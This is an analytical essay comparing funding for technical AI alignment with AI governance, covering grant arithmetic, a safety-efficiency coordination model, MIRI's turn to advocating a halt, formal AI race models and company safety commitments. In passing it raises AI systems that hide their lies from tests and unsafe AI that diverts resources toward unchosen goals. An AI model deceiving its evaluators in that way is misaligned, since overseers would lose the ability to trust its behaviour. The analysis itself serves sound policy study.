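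One critic argued that no AI can be aligned with humanity as a whole, because people's values conflict, and that the hope of a technical solution encourages companies to go faster. Another reader replied that an AI aligned with any psychologically normal person would be good enough for people to survive. This reply is sensible if survival is the goal, but it leaves open who that person should be.

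The figures from 2023 are no longer good evidence of a shortage of money. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security, and recruiting and training people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover more than alignment research and don't show how many able researchers the foundation has found to fund, but they make it hard to argue that governance has deprived technical work of funds.

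The field may now be short of people who can decide where the money should go. Coefficient Giving says on a recruitment page that its biggest constraint is people rather than funding. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another appeal for applicants, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have an incentive to overstate the importance of a vacancy, so these claims call for some caution. If they are broadly right, though, one more competent person to judge the laboratory's proposals may do more good than giving the laboratory another million dollars, and that person would also help the policy institute.

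The supporter of technical work who expected companies to adopt cheap methods also observed that few people have the skills for both AI research and political advocacy. Hiring a lobbyist at an institute therefore seldom takes a researcher away from a laboratory.

### Slow and uncertain feedback

Technical work seems to get faster and clearer feedback than governance work. A researcher who tries a new training method can often measure within weeks whether the model deceives its users less. Someone who recommends a licensing law may wait ten years for it to pass, and even then cannot observe what would have happened without it.

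In 2020, Muehlhauser described a worse difficulty in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Grantmakers often don't know whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm, which Muehlhauser calls "sign uncertainty". Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might leave the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards.

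He gives a worked example. A $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Another grant of the same size is just as likely to produce the benefit but also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

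or one unit for every $50,000. If the chance of harm rose to 40 percent, the second grant would be worth nothing. Muehlhauser had met this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment grants, although he found some of it in both.

The arithmetic is a good reason to hesitate over advocacy, but also a reason to fund governance *research*. If research could show in advance when the second grant would do harm, the foundation could refuse it in those cases. The expected value would return to 40 units, so the research would be worth 20 units on this one decision. Open Philanthropy followed roughly this reasoning and gave part of its governance money to people trying to find out which goals were worth pursuing.

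It is unclear whether such research produces useful results. By 2021, after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser thought there was very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm, and perhaps less than a few years earlier. Several people, including him, had tried to clarify the question without obvious success. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) took another approach in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, asking 229 knowledgeable people how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals. They received 107 responses. A donor can use such a survey to see where experts agree, but their agreement doesn't show that work on those goals gets results.

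Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals in the 2020 post, but by April 2023 he had 12. Even so, he warned that any of them could do more harm than good, and he knew of none that anyone had worked out in enough detail to enact immediately. More recently, Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, still finds near-term policy confusing apart from two recommendations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Marsh traces the effects of each proposal through detailed scenarios of the future, and some proposals that look excellent at first fail this test. This method can catch mistakes with little effort before they become law, but it is only as reliable as the scenarios.

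Dafoe had answered the complaint about feedback earlier in 2020, starting from his estimate that most of the value of governance research lies outside its written answers. In his Future of Humanity Institute essay, he calls this the field-building model and contrasts it with a product model, which suits work with a definite goal, such as a COVID-19 vaccine. He guesses in a footnote that the research product accounts for less than half of the value of technical safety work too. Both figures are guesses, but if they are right, even a successful experiment leaves most of the benefit of technical research unmeasured. Technical and governance research would then differ in degree, and by less than the contrast between an experiment and a law suggests.

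In at least one case, expertise was ready when politicians needed it. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, and the defence scholar Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report for it on the danger. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed to draft a bill with their staff. Nunn later recalled that building a consensus among senators took three or four weeks. According to Open Philanthropy, the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

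This case is strong evidence that governance research can produce quick, visible results, but Muehlhauser chose it as an inspiring success, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens. It also doesn't refute the sceptic about government, because engineers in 1991 already knew how to take a warhead apart. They lacked money and political support, which a legislature can supply.

Quick feedback is also less useful when the models being tested differ from the ones that would be dangerous. Researchers can learn within weeks that a training method stops a current model from lying, but the same method may fail on a system clever enough to hide its lies.

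### Rules that fix the wrong target

The case against regulating early is that rules are hard to change and nobody knows what the most advanced AI will be like in ten years. *How I Approach AI Policy* notes that some people expect AI that will soon do all human intellectual work by itself, while others think this is impossible and expect only very good versions of today's language models. A rule designed for one of these futures may be useless or harmful in the other. An opponent of early regulation made the same point in another online debate, arguing that AI good mainly at tutoring will need different rules from AI good mainly at war.

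A rule based on computing power can become outdated as training methods improve. Muehlhauser suggested controlling the export of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, such as the amount that $1 billion would buy in 2023. Suppose a law sets such a limit at 100 units, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three years, 12.5 units would be enough to train a model as capable as the ones the law was meant to control. Muehlhauser also noted that developers can use a large model's output to train a much smaller one to similar performance, so he wanted to restrict some kinds of access to large models as well as their export.

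The economist Tyler Cowen objected to much of the list. He called the requirement for security features on chips a proposal for "a complete surveillance society", expected it to drive activity underground, and complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind it. He was less worried about some of the other proposals, provided officials applied them liberally. He noted that new iPhones also need regulatory approval, and that this has not held them back much.

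Waiting is also risky, because governments may act anyway. Even the sceptic about government sympathised with people who go into policy to make official interference smaller and saner. If a legislature is going to pass something after the next accident, the law is likely to be hasty unless a careful rule is already in place. A statute can also require an agency to review a threshold every year, which makes the choice of target less permanent.

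Early precautions have some precedent. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safeguards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, before they knew how dangerous the work would be. The opponent of early regulation replied that those biologists had hands-on experience of the technique, while nobody had experience of the AI that people fear. This reply is somewhat weaker now that AI has improved, but it still applies to systems far more advanced than today's.

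The better answer is to begin with rules that are useful in many possible futures. Fist and Khan take this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a response to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to pace the development of the most advanced systems. They found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but were less sure how much this would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be. They still thought some preparation was warranted. A low-regret policy does little harm if the fear behind it proves mistaken. Compulsory accident reports are probably one, because a regulator can use them whether AI becomes a tutor or a weapon. But the objection to early rules still mostly applies to a ban on training large models.

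### Whether governance is the speculative part

Like governance, technical research can be speculative. The writer who wanted more people in alignment doubted that mathematical proofs or the theory of rational choice would help with real AI systems, and said that trying to understand a neural network from the inside often felt like doing basic particle physics two hours before switching on a nuclear reactor. Some governance work, meanwhile, is concrete. For example, an auditor can find out this month whether a company's models are secure against theft.

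Open Philanthropy called the issues raised by transformative AI "speculative" when it explained why few people in AI governance shared its focus. It uses "transformative AI" to mean software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These issues are uncertain because they concern AI much more powerful than any that exists, and research on how to align such AI is uncertain for the same reason. A donor who dislikes speculation should therefore prefer tests of present systems and audits of present companies, and has no general reason to prefer technical work to governance.

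The same charge can be made against technical research. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) was written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how AI and automated decisions affect people. It criticises a whole way of thinking about long-term AI risk, but its examples of where the resources go are mostly alignment programmes. It treats alignment research as speculative and accountability work as concrete. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that imagined catastrophes draw money and attention away from present harms such as discrimination by algorithms, election misinformation and poor conditions for the workers who train AI.

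Loi and colleagues mainly criticise a kind of expected-value calculation. If a project reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives, then the project saves ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any project that helps people now. But the one in a million is somebody's judgement about an unprecedented event, and nobody can check it against a record of past cases. Loi and colleagues also think such calculations leave out whatever is hard to quantify, including human dignity and the slow decay of democratic institutions. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term harms could support each other in theory, but they think this fails in practice when one side's method guarantees that its own concerns always rank first.

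The criticism is strong against anyone whose case depends on trillions of future people, but many people's case does not. A 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would mean about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The 1 percent figure is a judgement, but so is Loi and colleagues' belief that human rights violations could erode democracy and so lead to the collapse of civilisation. They say that part of their argument needs more empirical research. Governments often have to act on judgements like these. In 1991, Nunn and Lugar had no past cases to consult, because no nuclear superpower had collapsed before.

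## The case that each can partly make up for the other

A donor might accept that governments cannot require a method nobody has invented, and that a method does no good if nobody applies it, without thinking that either kind of work has to succeed completely. On this third view, good technical work can make up for weak institutions, and strong institutions can make up for mediocre technical work. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an unsigned essay on the website Arbital, sets out the view in detail. (Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, may have written it. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* gives its subject as the design of "safe, efficient AI systems", and those are the essay's own terms.)

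In the essay, a technical solution is anything that improves the systems themselves, and a social solution is anything that keeps people from using unsafe ones. Social solutions include laws, treaties and informal understandings among researchers.

### How big a gap society can manage

An efficient system does its job as cheaply and as well as any other system people could build at the time. If the cheapest available system does a task for $1 and a safe one costs $10, the safe system is 10 percent efficient. A safe system works the way its user would want, and the essay measures safety by the share of the output the user keeps. An AI trader that earns $100 and diverts $5 to a purpose its owner didn't choose is 95 percent safe.

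If people could build systems that were both efficient and safe, nobody would gain much by using anything else, and it would hardly matter how badly society coordinated. Otherwise, users have to trade safety against efficiency. Suppose one system is perfectly safe but 90 percent efficient, while another is fully efficient but 95 percent safe. For the same money, the first produces 90 units, all for its owner. The second produces 100, but 5 go to purposes that no person chose, which leaves the owner with 95. An owner who cares only about returns will choose the second.

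That loss would not stay small enough to tolerate, because people reinvest what their systems earn, so resources in efficient, unsafe systems grow faster than the rest. According to the essay, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply their proportional influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. One way to reach the lower figure is to assume that ordinary resources grow by 3.8 percent a year, roughly as fast as an economy, and unsafe ones by 38 percent. With continuous compounding, the ratio of unsafe to ordinary resources then rises by a factor of e^(0.342 × 10), or about 31, in ten years. If ordinary resources instead grow by 7.7 percent, which is closer to the return on invested capital, and unsafe ones by 77 percent, the factor is about 1,000. Unsafe systems that started with 1 percent of the world's resources would have about 24 percent after ten years in the slower case and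 91 percent in the faster one.

By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent advantage would raise their relative influence by only 4 to 8 percent in a decade. According to the essay, there is a good chance that society can handle a 10 percent gap, but it is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one.

The larger the gap, the more coordination is required. Engineers generally prefer to work on projects they think are good for people, which makes unsafe projects slightly harder to carry out and might be enough to cover a small gap. A modest gap might need regulation, but only where AI is most productive, and the rules would only have to make unsafe projects a little more difficult. With a tenfold gap, every country would have to resist a huge temptation for as long as the gap lasted. The author would be surprised if countries managed that, and points to the difficulty of nuclear disarmament.

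The author therefore thinks technical researchers should aim high but need not aim for perfection. Raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 percent to 90 percent is worth more than raising it from 1 percent to 10, because society has a reasonable chance of coping with what remains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that when a safe design performs worse than a less safe one, researchers should usually try to improve the safe design's performance, and should measure the difference on realistic tasks. For example, an AI system that reasons in words people can read is easier to check than one that does not, but developers need to know how much worse it is at the job.

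The advice changes if AI develops extremely fast. Suppose the first developer could go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority in a week, with no competitor close behind. A safe system that worked at a tenth of the speed would take ten weeks and might still get there first. The important step would then be raising the efficiency of safe systems from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. The essay's author thinks this scenario is unlikely.

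### Complements at low efficiency, substitutes at high

The essay gives rough judgements about 10 percent and tenfold gaps but no table of probabilities, so the figures below are invented to show what its argument implies for the cross-difference test. Each is the chance that society copes with advanced AI.

| Efficiency of safe systems | Weak coordination | Strong coordination | Gain from stronger coordination |
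|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Raising efficiency from 1 percent to 10 percent adds 0.05 under weak coordination and 0.35 under strong coordination, so the two kinds of work are complements over that range. Raising it from 10 percent to 90 percent adds 0.75 under weak coordination and 0.55 under strong coordination, so there they are substitutes. Coordination helps most at 10 percent efficiency, the middle row. When safe systems are much less efficient than unsafe ones, even strong institutions usually fail to hold back the unsafe ones, and when safe systems are nearly as efficient, most people will use them anyway.

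Two people could agree about every number in the table and still disagree about whether governance and technical work are complements, because they disagree about which rows describe the current situation. The top rows fit the view that alignment has barely begun, and the bottom rows fit the view that companies already have decent methods that only need to get cheaper.

A donor can also use the table to choose the next grant. If safe systems are at 1 percent and coordination is weak, either improvement alone adds only 0.05, while both together add 0.40. A donor with enough money should then pay for both, or find another donor to pay for the one they leave out. If safe systems are at 10 percent, the technical step adds 0.75 and the coordination step adds 0.35, so a donor who thought the two steps equally expensive and equally likely to succeed would choose research. People rarely agree that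 the steps are equal in these ways, and much of the argument about pausing AI is about how likely each is to succeed.

### If development stops

Governance could in principle be a nearly perfect substitute for technical research for as long as it halted the development of more powerful AI. If every country stopped building such systems and prevented anyone else from doing so, the unsafe ones would not exist, and nobody would yet need a technical solution. In the table, this would be a third column with a high chance of coping in every row, and technical progress would add almost nothing.

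In one online debate, a participant argued that either a complete technical solution or competent global governance would mostly be enough. Governments able to stop AI worldwide could probably solve many other problems too, and prosperity could come from other technologies. With a complete technical solution, the first people in control would mostly be researchers at large companies, whom the participant trusted to aim for something good for everyone. Another participant thought it quite a gamble to rely on a lead researcher to turn down almost unlimited power. A third expected both fields to fall far short of perfection, so that people would have to make do with poor versions of each. The first participant still wanted people to pursue both as vigorously as possible, so they disagreed mainly about how much an extreme case can teach.

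We learn rather little from this. In the invented table, 90 percent efficiency is nearly enough even with weak coordination, but nobody has shown how to reach 90 percent so far, and partial success in either field leaves a lot of work for the other. A halt also differs from a technical solution in that governments have to keep enforcing it every year, whereas a method remains available once researchers have found it.

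### MIRI's change of course

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in alignment research, shifted its main effort to stopping the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the new top priority as broad public communication and policy change. MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic that people would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop this development for a very long time, until the world finds "some realistic path forward".

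Duleba (2024) states the aim more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI wants to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier (most advanced) AI systems worldwide, and believes that nothing less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. MIRI has kept doing some technical work. A member of its communications team later described a new technical governance team and some remaining alignment research, "though much less than before".

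MIRI and the Arbital essay agree that the worse the technical solution, the more drastic the coordination has to be. The essay treats this as a reason to work on the technical solution, because it is sceptical of most social ones, particularly the draconian kinds that could deal with a very large gap. MIRI concludes the opposite because it thinks the technical solution is even less likely to arrive in time. MIRI's decision is therefore mostly a judgement about chances of success, and someone could accept the whole efficiency model and reach either conclusion.

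One private donor reached a similar conclusion in November 2024 and published the calculation behind it. The donor had worried about AI for about a decade and had been even more pessimistic about policy than about research. By 2024, it had become almost respectable to discuss the danger that AI might kill everyone, and a California safety bill had attracted wide support before the governor vetoed it. Meanwhile, experts still disagreed about which kinds of alignment research were promising.

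The calculation treats a donation to research like a vote, which changes an election only if the result would otherwise be a tie. A donation solves alignment only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of the cost of the solution. The donor guessed that alignment would cost about $100 billion to solve and that people would spend about $1 billion on it. If both guesses were fairly exact, another donation would have practically no chance of making the difference. But the guesses are very uncertain. If each could easily be ten times too high or too low (a standard deviation of one factor of ten on a logarithmic scale), there is about an 8 percent chance that spending covers the cost, and a donation has some chance of making the difference.

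Money for policy did about three times as much good as money for research under the donor's preferred figures, and more than 1,000 times as much under somewhat more pessimistic ones. Research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without any government action was close to 50 percent. The donor admitted that the figures were made up and that the decision to support policy had come first. The calculation is still useful because it identifies the belief that matters most. Two donors who agree about everything else will give to different places if one thinks alignment has about a 50 percent chance of being solved and the other thinks it needs a hundred times more money than it has.

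The election analogy also leaves out partial progress, because an election has only one threshold. Research that fails to solve alignment can still narrow the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. In the efficiency model, narrowing that gap reduces how much coordination society needs, almost regardless of the gap's size.

### Whether research must wait for a pause

A stronger claim is that technical work can be useful only after a pause, because researchers will otherwise run out of time. By the cross-difference test, this makes research and governance complements, even though it sounds like an argument against technical research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs 30 years of work at the present rate and that companies will build superintelligent AI in 10. Doubling the research effort cuts the work to 15 years, which is still too long. A ten-year pause gives researchers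 20 years, which is too short at the present rate. With both, researchers need 15 years and have 20, so they succeed. If the pause lasts 25 years, they have 35 and finish at the present rate, so the extra effort doesn't affect whether they finish in time.

Whether to fund technical research now therefore depends on how long the pause is expected to last. People who expect a short one have strong reason to fund the research now, so that it is far enough along when the pause ends. Only people who expect a pause of several decades, or who think the research has no chance of success without a pause, can reasonably let it wait. The claim that research cannot succeed without a pause is the reverse of the sceptic's view that governments can do nothing useful until researchers have solved alignment. If both were true, neither governments nor researchers could do anything useful first, so at least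 one must be too strong.

The donor who made the voting calculation suggested how a pause might work inside a company. The company would stop developing more powerful models, learn all it could about aligning its current one, and publish a report on how it would use a more capable model to improve alignment. It would resume development only if outside researchers strongly agreed that the report was reasonable.

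Some people at AI companies reply that they need the most advanced models to learn how to align them, so a pause would also stop the most useful safety research. The donor thought companies could do nearly as well with models three-quarters as good as the best, and that much worthwhile research does not need the best models. Companies could also study one another's existing models. This answer is persuasive for a pause of a few years, because researchers would still have plenty to learn from present models. It is weaker for a pause of several decades, because some faults may appear only in systems more capable than any that researchers would have.

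Another worry is that chips would pile up during a pause, so AI would leap ahead when it ended. The donor replied that a pause would also reduce demand for chips and so slow their development, and that people who fear such a leap should also favour slower hardware progress.

#### Feasibility

The usual objection to a worldwide halt is that it won't happen. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), such agreements are difficult because, if officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, they may accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration,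 already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

American public opinion is less of an obstacle to a halt than it might seem. The philosophy teacher cites figures, collected by an AI agent, from a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In another poll, from October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. But a halt also requires trust that foreign governments will slow down, and voters can want their own government to slow down without having that trust.

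Governments may be able to trade technology as well as promises. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side is better off keeping to the bargain, so no world government has to enforce it. When the rewards of winning are high, however, the bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

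Even the private donor thought a pause probably would not work. A year after the first calculation, the donor called a global ban on unsafe AI a bad plan, preferred it only because every other plan seemed worse, and put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent. It is legitimate to choose the least bad plan, but the ban is the least bad only if the alternatives are nearly hopeless, and someone with moderate confidence in technical research does not need a plan that its own supporters expect to fail.

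#### Lost research

A campaign for a halt might also draw good researchers away from alignment and then fail because they are mediocre campaigners. One commenter on MIRI's (2024) strategy announcement wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could manage work that needs quite different skills.

In the invented table, technical progress from 10 to 90 percent efficiency helps most when coordination is weak. A failed campaign leaves coordination weak, so abandoning the research would do the most harm if the campaign failed. MIRI can answer that its researchers were not going to reach 90 percent, and it is well placed to judge its own research. Its judgment is weaker evidence about other people's research, which used different methods.

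### Whether safer methods make rivals take more risk

In the efficiency model, coordination stays fixed while the technical solution improves. But AI developers with better safety methods may build riskier systems, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. If it is strong enough, the added risk offsets part of the safety gained from technical progress, and good technical work makes up for weak institutions less well than the table indicates.

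#### Racing by cutting precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the first formal models of a race between several teams to develop AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

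Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. On the other side, it adds the same tiny amount of risk whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, at

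s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own precautions, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The next table uses this formula to calculate the chance that the winner's AI is safe. A higher μ means that winning the race depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people might raise μ by directing research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks gives little advantage. Diplomacy or agreements between companies could lower enmity.

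| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Higher μ (μ = 2, e = 1) | 100% | 40% |
| Lower enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 100% | 40% |
| Both changes | 100% | 80% |

With five teams, the technical change adds 20 percentage points when enmity is high and 40 when it is low, so the technical and political changes complement each other. With two teams, either change is enough by itself, so they are substitutes. As in the efficiency model, the two kinds of work are complements when the situation is bad and substitutes when it is nearly good enough.

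Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely in the model. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. In a later model of races between states, the effect is more mixed, since states may also discover that they are far apart and relax.

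In this model, a team can choose only how many precautions to take, and nothing makes a given precaution easier to take or more effective. The model therefore doesn't show that better safety methods backfire, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do.

#### When a safer technology raises the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) does include such improvements in its model, in which two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state's knowledge can rise from level 1 to level 3, with a fixed chance of going up a level each period. In each period, a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, the technology is perfectly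 safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The weaker version carries a 5 percent risk each time a state deploys it. They vary the risk of the most powerful version and look at what the states do, assuming the safest outcome where several are stable. Working through their equations with these settings gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

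| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if they draw level, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful | 9.4% |
| 15% | Both deploy their most powerful version throughout | 16% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version throughout | 6.4% |

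In this example, cutting the risk from 25 percent to 15 percent makes disaster about four times as likely, because both states wait out of fear of the technology at 25 percent but no longer do at 15 percent. Every further cut helps, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can. But even at 6 percent, the world is slightly worse off than when the technology was too dangerous to use.

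Stafford and colleagues think something like this could happen with autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from weapons that choose targets without a human in the loop, partly because they fear terrible mistakes. Modest progress in safety might persuade governments that such weapons are good enough to field while they are still quite dangerous.

Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model, and often reduces it, but it also makes safety improvements more likely to backfire. Bitter enemies deploy their most powerful weapons regardless, so making those weapons safer helps. States on better terms might have waited, and a partial improvement in safety tempts them to deploy. This is almost the opposite of Krueger's "ditch of danger", in which progress in alignment does harm when institutions are weak. The results differ because Krueger imagines developers who would not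 deploy a badly behaved system at all, while the bitter enemies in this model would deploy nearly anything.

In the model, a state that is behind but still has a chance is also a dangerous competitor. If it badly wants to win, it may gamble on technology it barely understands, and the leader may then hurry to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A state that is far behind gives up, while one that has drawn level can compete with a version of the technology it understands. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this pattern. People who were losing an artificial race chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. An experiment with volunteers cannot show how governments would behave, but it suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on players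 being perfectly rational, as they are in the model.

#### How much of the gain survives

A net increase in risk is the extreme result. Trager, Bova and colleagues' *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) lets users explore a related model of competition between companies. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, opens *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* with a scenario in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems cheaply and tell every company. A few years later, the systems in use are as dangerous as before because companies have used the discovery to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk.

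Seat belts may encourage slightly faster driving, but they still save lives because most drivers are not in a race. Competition makes this extra risk-taking worse in AI development, and in the model it can cancel the whole benefit of a safety discovery. But according to a footnote, a rise in total risk requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The safety improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and a particular formula would have to determine who wins.

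The effect of safety research also depends on whether a company can go any faster. A company that already builds the most powerful system it can, regardless of danger, cannot trade extra safety for performance, so safety research always reduces the risk. A fairly careful company could still go faster, and a small improvement in safety may tempt it to do so. Safety research may therefore do the most good at the least careful companies, if they use it at all.

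This is an argument for combining safety research with limits on racing. Economists disagree less about that than about which limits work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a threshold number, companies race even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda told her school's news page (UChicago Harris, 2026) that such a company "may as well participate", since a catastrophe would affect it either way. Giving each company more resources makes disaster less likely below the threshold and more likely above it. A law that restricts computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many companies and increase it when there are few.

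Backing the most careful developer, another of the Arbital essay's social solutions, has a similar complication. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer often improves safety if it is much more careful than its rivals, but can make matters worse if it is only somewhat more careful. A careless developer may compromise on safety to keep up with a subsidised rival, whereas a careful one won't compromise much.

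Stafford and colleagues also suggest that safety researchers may sometimes do better to hold back a partial result until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or to work on the safety of a less powerful technology that states could use instead. They add that sharing safety research is not always harmful. Their advice is hard to follow, because a researcher would have to know how hostile the rivals are and whether only fear holds them back. A company that has already released its most powerful system is easier to judge, since fear did not stop it.

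## Whether AI companies adopt safety methods without outside pressure

Safety research makes a careless company less dangerous only if the company uses it. The earlier calculation of private and public losses suggests that companies will adopt methods that save them more than they cost and neglect those that mainly protect other people.

### A method that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety method that companies adopted without outside pressure. Raters compare two of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The company then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

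In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to teach an AI system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from about 900 human choices between short video clips. The method became a standard step in making chatbots, though no law required companies to use it. In one July 2026 dataset, the number of papers about it on the preprint server arXiv rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Those counts measure researchers' attention, so they are only a rough guide to what companies do, and some of the increase comes from the growth of AI research as a whole.

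Companies had a good commercial reason to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times as large. The method therefore had a negative "alignment tax", meaning that it made the product better, and a company that ignored it would have sold a worse one. RLHF's success shows that safety methods spread when they have no net cost, which hardly anyone disputes. It is poor evidence that companies would adopt methods that make a model slower or delay its release. It also fits Critch's suspicion that alignment research brings releases forward, since a chatbot that ignored instructions would have had few customers.

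### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share. His half-dozen unnamed sources said that the team got far less in the company's quarterly budgets and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

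According to one of these sources, nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 without formally breaking its promise. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply later grew fivefold, the promised computing power would be 4 percent of the new total.

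OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and his sources had reasons to be unhappy with the company. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied with a description of an approach based largely on rigorous testing of models under development. That choice is what we would expect from the arithmetic about private losses, because testing a model that is about to go on sale protects the company, while research on systems that don't exist yet mostly protects other people.

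The Superalignment case is stronger evidence about whether companies will invent safety methods than about whether they will use them. OpenAI might have denied its own team resources and still adopted the same results if a university had published them. For the donor choosing between a laboratory and an institute, this favours the laboratory, because outside researchers can do work that companies neglect.

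### How companies score against their commitments

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far all 16 had kept them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two members of the team independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

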